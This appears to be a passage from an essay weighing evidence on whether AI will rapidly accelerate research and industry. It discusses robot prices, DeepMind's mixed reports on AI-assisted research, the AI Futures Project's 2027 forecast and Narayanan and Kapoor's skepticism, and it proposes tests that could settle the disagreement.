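If AI could build laboratories, robots and factories, their shortage might be temporary. Prices are one indication of how close this is. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. At that rate, a fivefold drop would take about 14 months. The average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall by a similar factor, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing.

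The total supply of equipment also grows slowly. In the United States, the amount of capital used in production rose 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. If robots could build more robots and double their number every year, there would be about 1,000 times as many after a decade, and skeptics could no longer assume that the supply of physical work is nearly fixed. Nothing yet suggests that robots are close to this. A robot that packs car parts doesn't make its own motors, and someone would still have to mine the metal, generate the power and find the land.

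The AI Futures Project agrees that the barriers are higher in industry than in office work, especially if the work means building robots and refitting factories. It thinks they can be overcome, because AI could help with both the engineering and the paperwork. That seems plausible over decades, but over the next few years it depends on AI being good at the kind of work where there is least evidence of its ability.

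Institutions may also move faster when they have rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It observes that one hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors before it could use an AI tool for predicting blood infections, while many doctors just began asking ChatGPT about their patients. Governments and armies may feel the same pressure if they think another country is ahead.

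The two sides disagree even about how much doctors were using AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Differences in the questions and respondents could easily explain the gap.

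Bold users matter most when they can act alone. A doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone, but an airline can't modernize air traffic control by itself. Amodei similarly notes that people mostly adopt new consumer technologies in the end, while the technologies that stay blocked, like nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision.

Competition can shorten the time an application waits to be read, but it doesn't provide evidence about whether a drug works. A country that approves a medicine after a smaller trial gets the medicine sooner but discovers the drug's faults later, when its own patients are already taking it.

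### AI research as a test

AI companies ought to be the first to benefit if AI can speed up invention, because they have few of the problems that slow down a drug company or a steelmaker. They have the best models, their staff know how to use them, and no regulator has to approve each experiment.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The lab attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

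The lab's use of AI had grown quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the lab's safety report on the model, which found that AI did at least about three quarters of the work on 44% of code changes in April and 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Huxiu explains that the lab counted the other 11.9% as fully autonomous because they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

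Amdahl's law could explain why large amounts of AI-written code made so little difference. If researchers spent a quarter of their time writing code and AI made that part ten times faster, the whole process would run only 1.29 times faster. If people also had to spend extra time checking the code, even that gain might disappear.

Less than two months later, in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. He also credited it with the faster release schedule (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), but he didn't claim that the process runs without people.

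Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown between the report and the interview, and four releases in five weeks don't necessarily mean four times the progress. AI could also contribute a lot while the trend stays steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more help to maintain its pace, and AI may have been supplying that help. Kavukcuoglu may also have had a commercial reason to present the lab's progress favorably.

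Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. With so much computing power being added at once, it would be hard to attribute even a clear acceleration in progress to AI's help. The report is the better evidence because it compares AI use with a measure of progress, but it covers one lab over a short period and can't show what would have happened without AI.

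### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project expects the acceleration to come very soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

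Their earlier forecasts gave later dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a lower standard, an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had just moved his middle estimate for such an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. A change of more than a year in three months shows that the group takes new evidence seriously, but also that its dates are far from settled.

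The main evidence for the November forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. DeepMind's report seems to conflict with this. Labs may differ, and how much faster researchers work is not the same as how fast their models improve, since a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for a training run.

The forecast gives dates for what AI can do, but not for when a factory or clinic would use the results. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains how the group expects AI's abilities to lead to practical use. AI would first improve itself inside the labs, where there are few rules and the staff already use the latest models. The resulting superintelligence would then help overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

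So the group assumes that sufficiently capable AI will find ways around physical limits, not that there are none. The evidence for this assumption is much thinner than the evidence about coding. Even if the 2027 forecast is right, a trial that gives patients a drug for 52 weeks would still take at least a year. To speed up medicine as much as it had sped up programming, AI would have to make such trials unnecessary or run many more of them at once.

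Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because AI can't remove the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems just by improving its own design. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether AI reduces the number of experiments a project needs. A company could assign similar problems at random to teams with and without the latest models, give every team the same laboratory equipment, and count the experiments each team ran before it succeeded. If the AI teams finished sooner but ran just as many experiments, the skeptics would be right that AI mainly saves thinking time. If they ran a tenth as many, Amodei's forecast would look much more likely.

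Drug trials could show whether AI has become better at predicting what happens in people. At the usual Phase II success rate of about 33%, the chance that 11 or more of 20 drugs would succeed is only about 3.5%. If AI doubled the rate to 66%, the chance would be about 90%. Twenty more completed trials of drugs with AI-chosen targets would therefore provide strong evidence, provided that the companies named the drugs in advance and counted any they dropped without announcing it.

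AI labs could run a similar test on themselves by giving some teams last year's model and others the newest one, with equal computing power. The labs already have the means to do this, but they may be unwilling to slow down half of their researchers. The results would help settle whether DeepMind's report or its chief's later remarks are more accurate, and would directly test the AI Futures Project's main evidence.

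The supply of physical inputs is easier to track. If robot prices began to halve every year or two, or if companies using AI built laboratories in half the usual time, it would be much harder to argue that AI can't increase the supply of physical inputs it lacks. Anyone can also check how long regulators take to decide and how many hours people spend using AI for each kind of work.

The predicted dates also differ enough to help test the two views. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. They answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Both could be right if AI transformed research inside a few companies while factories, hospitals and roads stayed much the same. The dispute would then be about how long that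 difference could last, and Narayanan and Kapoor's answer of "decades" will take much longer to test.
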